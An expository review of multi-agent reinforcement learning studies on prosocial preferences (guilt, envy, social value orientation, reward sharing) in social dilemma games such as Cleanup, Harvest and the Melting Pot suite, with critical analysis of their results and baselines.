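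With a = 5, an envious cleaner in the first group has an envy penalty of (5/4) × 12 = 15 points per step. A fine takes 1 point from the cleaner and 50 from an eater. The eater's running total drops far below zero and stays negative for about 50 steps, during which the cleaner's penalty is about 5 points per step smaller. So an envious agent has a strong incentive to fine richer agents, whether or not this helps anyone else.

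Three small games with two agents in separate rooms showed what these preferences do in isolation. In one game, an agent could press a button to send all its uneaten apples to the other. Guilty agents did this significantly more often than selfish ones, even though it could only lower their own return. In another game, envious agents pressed a button that destroyed the richer agent's apples, even though they gained none themselves. An envious agent's training reward falls when others do well, so envy counts as prosocial here only because it is a preference about fairness.

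### Guilt in Cleanup, envy in Harvest

In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents collected far more than selfish groups. Two of the five steadily cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group didn't lose much reward to fines. A guilty agent can directly reduce its guilt by cleaning, because cleaning grows apples for the agents that have fallen behind. Envy did not help in Cleanup. An envious agent can fine an eater, which lowers the eater's reward but doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

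Harvest gave the opposite result. Guilt produced only a small improvement. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to noise, because which agent is ahead depends on the exact layout of the apples, which changes quickly. Envy produced a much larger improvement, even when only one of the five agents was envious. The envious agent fined others when they ate too fast, and they learned to eat more slowly.

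Groups with envious agents ate many more apples than selfish groups did, but fines cancelled out a large part of that gain, since each fine offset 51 apples. The researchers measured the group's total return and not the envious agent's own, so the experiment shows that one such agent can help its group, but not that it benefits itself.

Groups in Cleanup did well only when guilty agents made up a large part of the group, and the researchers acknowledged that these agents are "quite exploitable". Based on the arithmetic above, one reason may be that a guilty agent among selfish ones usually earns less than they do, so it has no guilt penalty to avoid. If it cleans anyway, the selfish agents eat the apples, and their training reward gives them no reason to take a turn cleaning.

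### Better incentives or easier learning

Guilt could raise returns because it makes free riding less rewarding. It could also help agents learn, because it penalizes an agent as soon as it pulls ahead, whereas the damage to the river or the apple patches shows up much later. When Hughes and colleagues tested this second explanation by delaying the social part of the reward, guilt no longer helped in Cleanup and envy no longer helped in Harvest.

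If guilt worked only by making free riding less profitable, delaying the penalty should have weakened the effect without removing it, since the agent still receives the penalty eventually. The result therefore suggests that timing matters a great deal. But it doesn't fully distinguish the two explanations, because a late penalty may arrive when the agent is doing something else. An agent that eats, goes to clean, and only then receives its penalty could learn to avoid cleaning.

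If part of the benefit is easier learning, then selfish groups fail partly because they don't learn well enough. A selfish agent in Harvest would also gain from leaving the last apple in a patch, provided the others left it too. The experiment doesn't show how well selfish agents would do if they were better at connecting their actions with distant consequences.

The prosocial agents may also have had more information than the selfish ones. Hughes and colleagues let agents observe every player's running total at each step, but they do not state whether this included the selfish agents. These totals could help an agent whatever its preferences. An agent at the river cannot see the whole orchard, but it could tell from rising totals that apples are growing there. A fair control would give selfish agents the same observations and set both a and b to zero.

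### Aiming for a share of the reward

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, used a preference from social psychology called social value orientation. Each agent has a target for how reward should divide between itself and the others. The actual division is an angle:

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

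The agent trains on

own reward − w × |target angle − θ|

where w sets the strength of the preference. As in the 2018 experiments, the angle uses smoothed rewards. If an agent has recently earned 2 while the others averaged 6, θ is about 72°. This is 18° from the target of an altruistic agent (90°) and 27° from that of an agent that wants equal shares (45°). Doubling everyone's reward leaves θ unchanged, so the social term depends only on relative shares. An altruistic agent is drawn to cleaning because it feeds the others while the agent itself earns nothing.

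The researchers trained populations of 30 agents and drew five for each episode. Some populations shared one orientation, while others had orientations that varied around an average. The agents played Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with clearly separated patches of apples. The table gives average collective returns and equality after training.

| Population | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
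|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Altruistic populations earned the highest collective return in HarvestPatch, and populations averaging 75° earned the highest in Cleanup. Wanting equal shares helped little in HarvestPatch and hardly at all in Cleanup. This makes sense because selfish agents in HarvestPatch already earned nearly equal amounts, and a group with no apples has almost no inequality to correct.

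### Why the altruists' total misleads

An equality score of 0.29 is about what a population of 30 agents would get if 9 split all the reward equally and the rest received nothing. McKee and colleagues found that altruistic populations split into specialists, with a few agents collecting the apples while most served the others and earned little themselves. This is a version of the lazy agent problem, since some agents must take the reward even if every agent wants it to go to someone else.

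For this reason, the researchers also compared median returns, which show how a typical agent fared. In HarvestPatch, the median averaged 15.8 in uniform populations and 27.8 in mixed ones, and in Cleanup it averaged 4.2 and 14.4. These averages pool all the orientations, but they allow a rough estimate for the altruists. The medians fit the table only if its returns are totals for all 30 agents. Dividing the HarvestPatch totals by 30 gives an average of about 20 points for each selfish agent, 22 for each agent at 45°, and 52 for each altruist. If the medians of the selfish and 45° populations were close to their averages, as their high equality suggests, the altruists' median was only about 6. A typical altruist would then have earned much less than a typical selfish agent, even though the altruists' total was more than twice as large.

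It is less clear that mixing orientations explains the success of the 75° populations, since an orientation of about 75° could account for much of it without any mixing. McKee and colleagues trained uniform populations only at 0°, 45° and 90°, so they had none at 75° for comparison. At an average of 45°, where they had both kinds, the mixed populations did only slightly better. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of orientations was associated with a higher median in HarvestPatch when the average orientation was also high, but the researchers found no significant effect of this kind in Cleanup.

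The researchers also examined one successful mixed population in each game. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher angles left more endangered apples uneaten and kept farther away from others. In Cleanup, they cleaned more and more often left for the river while apples were still in view. Although populations with higher average angles earned more, the more altruistic members of these two populations tended to earn less relative to the others.

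### Choosing a fair selfish baseline

McKee and colleagues chose w, the strength of the social preference, by training populations of 20 altruistic agents and picking the value that gave the highest collective return. They then used that value for every population. The other orientations might have done better with a different w, so the comparison favors the altruists.

The 0° agents are also not quite selfish, because they can raise their training reward by making others poorer, as a competitor would. With a target of 0°, the formula subtracts w × θ, and θ rises when others earn more.

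Results from SocialJax show how much this might matter. Guo and colleagues trained agents with plain individual reward, with reward sharing and with social value orientation in nine games. As well as Clean Up and three versions of Harvest, the suite includes these games:

- In Coins, each of two players has a color. Any coin gives 1 point to the player who takes it, but taking a coin of the other player's color costs that player 2 points.
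- In Coop Mining, an agent can mine iron alone for 1 point, or two to four agents can mine gold together for 8 points each.
- In Mushrooms, some mushrooms reward the eater and others reward the rest of the group.
- In Gift Refinement, a token triples when an agent gives it away, and it can triple twice.
- In Prisoner's Dilemma Arena, agents collect "cooperate" or "defect" tokens, which determine their payoffs when they meet.

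In the table, "half sharing" means that an agent values a point earned by a co-player at half a point of its own.

| Game | Own reward only | Half sharing | Common reward | 0° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 162 | 164 | 12 | 162 |
| Harvest, open | 67 | 283 | 420 | 80 | 255 |
| Harvest, closed | 71 | 311 | 338 | 81 | 310 |
| Harvest, partnership | 69 | 292 | 342 | 77 | 234 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,780 | 970 | 0 | 1,411 |
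| Coop Mining | 446 | 741 | 726 | 210 | 648 |
| Mushrooms | 232 | 415 | 398 | 6 | 401 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 299 | 505 | 104 | 228 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma Arena | 144 | 260 | 227 | 23 | 53 |

In Mushrooms, agents trained only on their own reward collected 232 points, while 0° agents collected only 6. Altruists collected about 67 times as many points as the 0° agents, but less than twice as many as the agents trained only on their own reward. In Prisoner's Dilemma Arena, the choice of baseline reverses the result, because altruists earned more than twice as much as 0° agents but only about a third as much as agents trained only on their own reward. Other differences between the training runs may explain some of the gaps between the two baselines, but the gaps are too large to treat 0° as neutral. Guo and colleagues also tuned w on altruistic agents and reported their results by angle without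 error estimates.

Reward sharing allows a cleaner comparison, because an agent that shares none of its reward is a selfish agent. Agents trained on common reward outperformed agents trained on individual reward in all nine games. This is strong evidence that shared reward helps in social dilemmas, but the games are not a random sample of tasks. The researchers chose them because individual and group interests conflict, and they set the rate at which ore appears in Coop Mining to make sure it was a dilemma.

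The amount of sharing agents needed varied widely between games. In Coop Mining, agents only had to value a co-player's point at a quarter of their own to get within 5% of the best result. In Gift Refinement, they needed fully common reward, since a giver receives nothing unless others give in return. In open-field Harvest, altruistic agents earned less than agents with common reward and left more apples uneaten, about 38 compared with 24.

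### When equal rewards are the wrong target

Inequity aversion and the 45° orientation both treat a difference in reward as a sign that someone is being selfish. That works poorly when agents differ in what they can earn. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one prisoner has an earlier conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If this prisoner defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets five years and the cooperator gets three, so a direct comparison would make the defector look like the victim.

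In a later experiment, ten agents trained in a version of Harvest in which half received 1.5 points per apple and half received 0.5. Agents could zap one another, which removed the target from the game for 25 steps. Inequity aversion and social value orientation both gave agents a reason to harm the group. With inequity aversion, the low-reward agents received such large penalties for falling behind that they stopped moving, and the high-reward agents collected the remaining apples. With social value orientation, low-reward agents zapped high-reward ones because this narrowed the gap in rewards.

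Demir and colleagues rescaled each agent's smoothed reward by its own record so far:

rescaled reward = (current − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

They also let the social penalty be heavier for agents with more influence over the game, and they limited each agent to information from the agents it could see, including what those agents had learned about others. The low-reward agents stopped singling out the high-reward ones, and both types cooperated more. In a version of Coins with unequal rewards, agents also learned to take only coins of their own color, and did so faster than under the original rules.

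Rescaling compares each agent's result with the best that agent has done so far. If others have exploited an agent throughout the game, its best result is low, so a poor result can look satisfactory. The method needs evidence of what the agent could have earned, which the agent's history may not provide.

### Combining altruism with fairness

Altruism can leave all the work to a few agents, and fairness can leave everyone equally poor. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, trained agents on a formula that combines the two:

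u = (s × own^ρ + (1 − s) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here "own" and "other" are the agents' future returns, s is the weight on the agent's own return, and ρ controls the concern for fairness. At ρ = 1, the formula is an ordinary weighted sum, and lower values of ρ favor more equal outcomes. Most of the experiments used two agents. In Cleanup, the researchers chose s = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. With those settings, an even split of 8 points is worth 4 to an agent. The outcome is worth about 1.3 if its partner gets all 8 points and about 0.02 if the agent gets them all. Under an ordinary weighted sum, these outcomes would be worth 4, 5.6 and 2.4, so an agent would prefer to give everything away.

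The researchers made the work harder by having the cleaning beam fail half the time. The table shows results from ten training runs with each rule.

| Training reward | Points per episode, both agents | Runs in which both agents cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 310 | 9 of 10 |
| Common reward | 180 | 0 of 10 |
| Inequity aversion | 140 | 2 of 10 |
| Own reward only | 120 | 0 of 10 |

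In every run with a selfish pair, one agent cleaned while the other harvested, so the orchard still had fruit. The selfish cleaner resembles the player who yields in Chicken. Pairs with a common reward divided the work in the same way, although both agents would have benefited from a larger total.

When Wei and colleagues varied the weights, more altruism led agents to clean more, and more concern for fairness led them to divide work and reward more evenly. Extreme altruism made the division of both less equal again, as in McKee and colleagues' populations. Wei and colleagues found their preferred settings through a search, so careful tuning may explain part of the advantage over other rules.

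Their Harvest results are much weaker evidence, because they come from one training run for each rule. Pairs with the combined preference earned about 720 points per episode, compared with 580 for common reward, 490 for selfish agents and 430 for inequity-averse ones. Selfish pairs already had an equality score of 0.99, so inequity aversion had almost nothing to correct. Both agents in those pairs ate the apples too quickly, and at about the same rate.

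*Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (Gao and Ventresca, 2026) focuses more on how a social preference changes behavior than on whether it solves the dilemma. Its agents belonged to social networks and cared about some neighbors more than others. The choice of favored neighbors affected which agents fined others in Harvest and which cleaned in Cleanup, so agents' returns depended on their place in the network as well as their concern for others.

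In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) tried to base the strength of agents' guilt on human data instead of tuning it for high returns. In an earlier experiment, 40 people had chosen between a safe payoff and a risky lottery, sometimes on behalf of a partner. Mehta and Shah estimated how much more people's happiness fell after a partner's bad result when they had made the choice themselves. They used the estimate, 1.118, as the penalty weight for agents in a similar game.

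The guilty agents chose the safe option 46% of the time, close to the human rate of 48%, while selfish agents chose it 10% of the time. But the estimate has a standard error of 7.39, so the data are compatible with guilt having no effect. Each rule also had only one training run. The guilty agents' combined return was lower, at 18.4 compared with 22.7 for selfish agents. Some of that difference may be the guilt penalty, since Mehta and Shah do not specify whether they removed it from the total. Matching human behavior is a different goal from raising the group's return, and a preference that helps with one may hinder the other.

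### Pairing prosocial and selfish agents directly

In most of these experiments, every agent in a group had the same preference, or one drawn from the same range. The results show that groups with suitable social preferences can earn much more than selfish groups, but not whether one member would have done better by being selfish.

*Prosocial or Selfish?* (Sunder, Vig and colleagues, 2018) tested this on a small scale. Two agents negotiated over which of six clauses to include in a contract. Each clause had a positive or negative value for each agent, and neither knew the other's values. The agents exchanged up to 30 offers, and each lost 0.5 in training if they failed to agree. On a scale where 1 is the most an agent can earn from a contract, the best possible deals gave each agent about 0.70 on average.

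A selfish agent was rewarded with the points it earned from the deal. A prosocial agent received its own points only if both sides gained and no other deal could make one better off without hurting the other. For any other deal, it received −0.5. This encouraged the prosocial agent to find efficient agreements but gave it no reason to prefer a deal in which its partner got a larger share.

The researchers trained prosocial and selfish agents, then paired them with opponents they had not faced in training. The table shows the range of average scores an agent earned against these opponents.

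| Opponent | A selfish agent earns | A prosocial agent earns |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish stranger | 0.42 to 0.48 | 0.44 to 0.50 |
| Prosocial stranger | 0.70 to 0.75 | 0.51 to 0.68 |

Selfish agents outscored their prosocial opponents in every mixed pair. An agent also did better by being selfish when it faced a prosocial stranger. When it faced a selfish stranger, its disposition made little difference to its score, because a prosocial agent got worse terms but reached a deal at least 90% of the time, while two selfish strangers reached one only 59% of the time. The payoffs lie between those of a Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken.

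The two selfish strangers earned a total of 0.90, while every pair of strangers with at least one prosocial agent earned between 1.16 and 1.20. One prosocial agent was enough to raise the pair's total, but most of the gain went to its selfish opponent. Two selfish agents that had trained together, however, agreed 88% of the time and earned a total of 1.23, because one had learned to give way.

Sunder and colleagues also had 38 people negotiate with the agents and rewarded them for each game in which they outscored their opponent. The two selfish agents outscored the human in 61% and 68% of the games that ended in a deal, compared with 37% and 40% for the two prosocial agents. But the selfish agents' average scores were 0.58 and 0.61, hardly above the prosocial agents' 0.58 and 0.57. The selfish agents won more often mainly because the people facing them scored less.

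## Tests with unfamiliar partners in Melting Pot

Sunder and colleagues' selfish negotiators reached deals far more often with a partner they had trained with than with an unfamiliar selfish one. Agents that learn together adapt to each other's habits, but most of the experiments in Cleanup and Harvest scored each group only on how well agents that had trained together did with each other.

This can make any group look better than it is, but it hides a particular weakness of prosocial groups. If every agent trains on the group's total reward, each soon meets mostly cooperators. An agent that cooperates with everyone then gets as much reward as one that cooperates only with cooperators, so training doesn't reward recognizing defectors. Agents in a selfish group usually meet plenty of defectors and learn to cope with them.

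### How Melting Pot tests agents

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a test suite that measures how agents cope with partners they have never met. Agents first train together in a game, called a substrate, for as long as their developers like. In each test scenario, the researchers place some of these agents, the focal population, in the same substrate with a background population of unfamiliar bots. The focal agents can't train further during the test, and their score is their own average return, excluding what the bots earn.

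The researchers trained the bots to behave in particular ways, for example by rewarding them for collecting "defect" tokens. For more complicated behavior, they wrote short scripts that switch a bot between several trained behaviors. One bot in Clean Up, Melting Pot's seven-player version of Cleanup, cleans the river only while another agent is cleaning.

Most scenarios use one of three modes:

- In resident mode, focal agents outnumber the bots. This tests whether their cooperation survives a few strangers.
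- In visitor mode, bots outnumber the focal agents, often by seven to one. This tests whether an agent can fit in with an unfamiliar group.
- In universalization mode, there are no bots, and copies of a single trained agent fill every place. This exposes groups that depend on a fixed division of labor. In Metabolic Cycles, where agents carry molecules to keep two chemical reactions going, one selfish group averaged 238 points per agent in training but only 1.5 in this mode.

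Because returns differ widely between games, the researchers rescaled them so that the worst agent in each scenario scores 0 and the best scores 1. The worst agent is usually one that acts at random, and the best is usually an "exploiter", a selfish agent trained directly on that scenario. For example, when a single agent visits seven cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma game, the random agent earns 1.9 points and the exploiter earns 55.7. On this scale, a selfish agent that earns 30.9 points scores 0.54, and a prosocial agent that earns 5.7 scores 0.07.

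### The 2021 comparison

Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms: A3C, a well-established method; V-MPO, which had done very well on single-agent benchmarks; and OPRE, which was designed for games with several agents. Each had a selfish version and a prosocial version that trained on the group's average reward. The suite had 21 games and about 85 scenarios. Each agent trained for a billion steps, but each version had only one training run per game, so chance may explain some of the differences. The prosocial comparison covers only 17 games because the other four were zero-sum, which means the group's average reward was always zero.

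Overall, the prosocial versions did worse than the selfish ones. The table shows the average return per focal agent in four games, given as a range across the three algorithms.

| Game | Other players | Selfish agents | Prosocial agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | Training partners | 27 to 30 | 25 to 42 |
| Stag Hunt | Seven stag hunters | 30 to 34 | 16 to 21 |
| Stag Hunt | Seven hare hunters | 21 to 29 | 2 to 7 |
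| Bach or Stravinsky | Training partners | 8 to 11 | 8 to 11 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | Bots that choose Bach | 2 to 9 | 1 to 2 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | Bots that choose Stravinsky | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Training partners | 7 | 19 to 23 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Seven cooperators | 21 to 31 | 6 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Seven reciprocators | 33 to 52 | 8 to 10 |
| Commons Harvest (open) | Training partners | 16 | 51 to 66 |
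| Commons Harvest (open) | Training partners and two greedy bots | 16 | 16 to 25 |
| Commons Harvest (open) | Training partners and six greedy bots | 16 to 17 | 6 to 13 |

The first three games work like SocialJax's Prisoner's Dilemma Arena, with payoffs that depend on the tokens players have collected. Each game has eight players, and a player starts a meeting by firing a beam at another. In Stag Hunt and Bach or Stravinsky, prosocial agents did about as well as selfish ones or better in training, but much worse in most tests. Leibo and colleagues concluded that the prosocial agents had learned only to cooperate, which let defectors exploit them.

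That explanation fits some of these results better than others. A stag hunter who meets a hare hunter gets nothing, while the hare hunter gets 2. But in Bach or Stravinsky, two players get 3 and 2 if they choose the same composer and nothing if they don't, so nobody can gain by exploiting a partner. The bots stick to one composer, and the visitor has to follow. Prosocial agents also did worse than selfish ones among seven stag hunters, where cooperating was the right choice.

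### Why cooperators earned so little among cooperators

The Prisoner's Dilemma results are puzzling in a similar way. Two cooperators get 3 points each when they meet, and a defector gets 4 from a cooperator. This difference is far too small to explain why selfish visitors earned about four or five times as much as prosocial ones among seven cooperators. If players held only one kind of token, a prosocial visitor would have had about two meetings per episode, given its 6 points, while a selfish visitor would have had between five and eight. Prosocial agents would have had six to eight meetings per episode when playing with their training partners.

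The game's rules may explain this. After a meeting, the player with the lower payoff has to sit out for 200 of the episode's 1,000 steps, so a defector that exploits a cooperator can go straight on to the next one. If the payoffs are equal, the player that fired stays in. An agent trained on the group's average payoff gains little from staying in instead of its partner, so it may never have learned to fire first. If so, it lost turns to strangers that fired first, even though they cooperated with it.

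The reciprocators were also easy to exploit. Each cooperated until its partners had defected on it twice, then defected for the rest of the episode. A lone defector could take 4 points from each of the seven bots twice, or up to 56 points, before all of them retaliated. Leibo and colleagues thought the best strategy was probably to cooperate until near the end, but selfish agents had not learned to do this and still earned up to 52 points. Against stricter bots that retaliated after a single defection, selfish agents earned 24 to 33 points and prosocial agents earned 8 to 9. Stronger or better-aimed punishment could have changed the ranking.

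The prosocial agent's failures in these cases also have different causes. An agent that weighs both players' payoffs equally would hunt hare if it knew its partner hunted hare, and would choose Bach if it knew its partner always did. It fails in those games because it lacks experience with such partners. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma it would cooperate even with a known defector, so that loss comes from its preferences.

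### Cooperation under pressure

In the open version of Commons Harvest, sixteen players share an orchard with no walls. Selfish groups stripped it and earned 16 points per agent. Even agents acting at random earned 30, because they harvested too inefficiently to eat all the apples. Prosocial groups earned 51 to 66. Two unfamiliar, greedy bots wiped out most of this advantage, and with six, the prosocial agents scored lower than the selfish ones. The prosocial agents could have protected the apple patches by zapping the bots, but agents that train in a restrained group have little reason to learn this.

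In Clean Up, by contrast, Leibo and colleagues found that only prosocial training produced agents significantly better than random. Selfish groups earned nothing in training, while prosocial groups earned 37 to 189 points per agent. When three free riders joined four focal agents, selfish agents again earned nothing and prosocial agents earned 4 to 28. Agents visiting four altruistic bots could earn the most by eating apples while the bots cleaned. Yet selfish agents earned only 92 to 331 points there, compared with 291 to 380 for prosocial agents, possibly because the selfish agents had no apples to practice on in training.

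Selfish agents sometimes did badly even with partners they had trained with. Exploiters trained with the very bots they would meet, but they still earned nothing in the Clean Up scenario with three free riders. In Commons Harvest with two greedy bots, they earned 16 points per agent, the same as other selfish agents. Several exploiters learned together in these scenarios, each pursuing its own return. Leibo and colleagues suggested that exploiters might do better if they shared reward with each other.

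### Exploitation and failure to learn

Leibo and colleagues also attributed the prosocial agents' poor results to training on the group's average reward, which makes credit assignment harder and can produce lazy agents. This is a problem with the learning method, whereas exploitability has more to do with the agents' disposition. A better algorithm might let agents with the same preferences learn much faster.

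Training scores help to separate the two causes, because agents meet no strangers in training who could exploit them. The prosocial agents were also trained to maximize the group's average return, which is what the score measures. If a selfish group ends up with a higher average, the prosocial group has failed to learn higher-scoring behavior that was available to it.

All three prosocial versions scored lower in training than their selfish counterparts in four games: Metabolic Cycles, Pure Coordination, the open version of Territory, and the closed version of Commons Harvest. In Pure Coordination, two players each get a point if they have collected the same color when they meet, so a selfish agent has no reason to work against its partner. Sharing reward still lowered the average score from 4.4 to 3.9 with A3C, from 4.5 to 4.2 with OPRE, and from 4.1 to 3.0 with V-MPO. In the closed version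 of Commons Harvest, an agent can guard the entrance to a room full of apples, which gives even a selfish agent a reason to leave some so that more will grow. Selfish V-MPO agents earned 99 points in that game, while prosocial ones earned 26.

All three prosocial versions had higher training scores in five social dilemmas: Clean Up, Chicken, the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the open and partnership versions of Commons Harvest. So the overall ranking combines a vulnerability to unfamiliar partners with a learning problem that appears even among agents trained together. The ranking also depends on which scenarios the designers included. In several of them, such as the one where agents visit seven unconditional cooperators, the designers intended exploitation to be the right answer.

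### What the strangers gained

The main score doesn't include the bots' returns, so Leibo and colleagues measured those separately. They left out zero-sum games and scenarios where focal agents were in the majority. On average, the bots had higher returns with prosocial agents than with selfish ones. The exceptions were the chemistry and cooking games, where the prosocial agents had not learned to do their part.

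Prosocial agents usually did not increase inequality in the bots' returns either. In Chicken, they greatly raised the bots' average return but slightly increased inequality, probably because not every bot found a prosocial partner.

Some of this gain comes from the same cooperation that lowers the prosocial agents' scores. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gets 3 more points if its partner cooperates than if its partner defects, whatever the player does. The main score includes the points the focal agent loses by cooperating but not the 3 points a stranger gains. It is suitable for measuring whether an agent benefits from being prosocial, but it doesn't show much about whether others are better off with that agent around.

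### A larger suite and changed rankings

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 games and 250 scenarios, including games in which players have different roles. The researchers trained each version three times per game. They also added PopArt, a component that keeps learning stable when rewards vary greatly in size, to OPRE and A3C, which they now called ACB. In 2021, only V-MPO had used PopArt. A3C went from the weakest of the three algorithms on average to the strongest, and the researchers thought PopArt was the main reason.

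Prosocial agents again did worse overall but did best in Clean Up and in the open and partnership versions of Commons Harvest. This time they also did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt games, where they had done badly in most of the 2021 tests. The new suite had different scenarios, retuned algorithms and two-player versions of these games, and any of these changes could explain the reversal. The 2021 results in those two games are therefore weak evidence that prosocial agents generally fail with strangers. Both teams concluded that doing well across the suite would require agents that can be selfish or prosocial depending on the situation.

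The rescaled scores are also easy to misread. In Coins, the random agent did so badly that every trained agent got a high score, although none had learned to cooperate. In one Clean Up scenario, the exploiters did no better than random, so their score was not a useful upper limit.

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) describes agents that learn to influence what their co-players learn. In the open version of Commons Harvest, now with seven players, five copies of such an agent faced two greedy bots. The best agents reached a rescaled score of 1.63, higher than all the selfish and prosocial baselines. They also used a different kind of neural network, a transformer, which may account for some of the improvement.

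### What won the contest

In 2023, researchers held a public contest based on Melting Pot. The four games were Clean Up, the Prisoner's Dilemma, Territory: Rooms and Allelopathic Harvest, in which sixteen players must agree on which color of berry to plant. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that 23 teams reached the final, where their agents faced 51 scenarios they had not seen. Eight teams beat the best baseline from Melting Pot 2.0.

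The organizers wanted to measure cooperative intelligence, which they defined as an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare. But they ranked entries only by focal return, and entries with high focal returns often left the bots with low returns. This was worst for entries with hand-written rules, including the winner, which used no trained policy.

The winning team wrote separate rules for each game. In Clean Up, its agents first lined up along a wall. At step 35, the two nearest the river became cleaners and the others at the wall left to eat apples for the rest of the episode. In Territory: Rooms, where players earn reward from walls they claim and can permanently eliminate each other, its agents began with a fixed sequence of turns and shots. Any neighbor that didn't do the same had to be a bot, so the agents hunted the bots and spared each other. Videos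 of the submitted agents show two of them eliminating the only bot nearby and then dividing the territory peacefully.

Some learning entries also combined cooperation within the group with defection against outsiders. One leading team trained its agents on the sum of their rewards, and wanted them to cooperate with each other but defect against outsiders in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Another team used the group's average reward in Clean Up. It considered the same strategy ideal for the Prisoner's Dilemma, but its agents couldn't tell teammates from strangers, so it trained them simply to cooperate. An agent trained on a fully shared reward can therefore still exploit strangers, because the reward covers only its own team.

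In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined which abilities had helped the entries. The organizers had labeled each scenario with the social demands it made, such as reciprocity or following a convention. The researchers kept seven of these demands and estimated each entry's ability to meet each one, along with a "base chance" that replaces the ability when a scenario doesn't make that demand. The predicted score is the product of the seven numbers, one for each demand. For example, an entry with a base chance of 0.95 has a predicted score of 0.95⁷, or about 0.70, in a scenario that makes none of the demands. If its reciprocity ability is 0.6, its predicted score is about 0.44 when reciprocity is the only demand.

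Higher-scoring entries had clearly higher base chances, so they did especially well in scenarios that did not require these social abilities. Some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions. The leading teams may therefore have won largely through general competence, or by specializing in scenarios where cooperation didn't matter.

But the estimates are rough. An entry gets credit for reciprocity if it scores well in scenarios with that label, regardless of how it does so. Some labels apply to only a few scenarios, and time pressure, partner choice and ostracism always occur together, so the analysis can't separate them. Tešić and colleagues also did not account for differences between the four games, although Trivedi and colleagues had found that the top two teams excelled in some games and did very badly in others.

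Trivedi and colleagues concluded that future contests should use several measures of social welfare and rank teams separately for each game. The organizers planned a successor contest for agents built on language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes that contest, which also focused on unfamiliar partners.

### Training with more varied partners

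If agents fail with strangers because they have met too few kinds of partner, more variety in training should help. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) created this variety by giving agents different social value orientations in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. Each agent trained on its own reward times the cosine of its orientation angle, plus the others' average reward times the sine, which is a simpler rule than the one McKee and colleagues used.

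For the two-player games, the researchers trained four agents with angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, from slightly competitive to strongly prosocial. They then froze these agents and trained a new, selfish agent with them. For comparison, they trained another selfish agent with four frozen selfish partners. The experiment therefore tests the value of training with prosocial partners, not the value of being prosocial.

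The table shows average rescaled scores in Melting Pot 2.0 scenarios, based on three training runs.

| Game | Trained with varied partners | Trained with selfish partners |
|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 |

Training with varied partners helped slightly in Stag Hunt. The selfish partners always hunted hare, so the agent that trained with them learned to hunt hare with everyone. The agent with varied partners met both stag hunters and hare hunters, and learned to match whichever it was facing. In Chicken, it also learned to adapt, defecting against cooperators and yielding to defectors, but it scored lower than the agent trained with selfish partners. Madhushani and colleagues attribute the lower score to the test partners, most of which tended to defect.

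In Externality Mushrooms, practice with weaker partners apparently helped much more than practice with generous ones. When the researchers added earlier, less skilled versions of the training partners, scores rose to 0.764 with varied partners and 0.846 with selfish ones.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the training partners differed in how often they cooperated, but none based its choices on what the other player did. Defecting was therefore the best response to all of them, and the new agent learned to defect against everyone. Many of the test partners reciprocated, including several that played tit-for-tat, copying the other player's last move. An agent can learn that cooperating with such partners earns more reward only if it meets some of them in training.

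## Selection and partner choice: whether prosocial dispositions survive competition

In the experiments so far, researchers decided which agents would be prosocial, and an agent kept its disposition no matter how little reward it earned. Under natural selection, or any training scheme that copies successful agents and discards the rest, a disposition that doubles a group's total reward can still die out if the agents that have it earn less than the agents around them.

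### Evolving an inner reward

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, ran this kind of competition in Cleanup and Harvest. They kept a population of 50 agents and drew five for each episode. Each agent learned from its game reward plus an inner reward, which a tiny neural network computed from the recent rewards of all five players. Depending on the network's weights, other agents' rewards could raise an agent's inner reward, lower it or leave it unchanged.

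Selection adjusted these weights. Once agents had played enough episodes for a reliable score, the system replaced the settings of low scorers with copies of high scorers' settings, with small random changes. An agent's score was a running average of its individual return and did not include the inner reward.

One of the two things the researchers varied was whether agents met at random or played with others of similar cooperativeness, which is called assortative matching. In Cleanup, the system ranked agents by how long they had cleaned in their last episode. In Harvest, it ranked them by how far their return fell below the group's average, a cruder measure, since an unskilled agent would also rank as cooperative.

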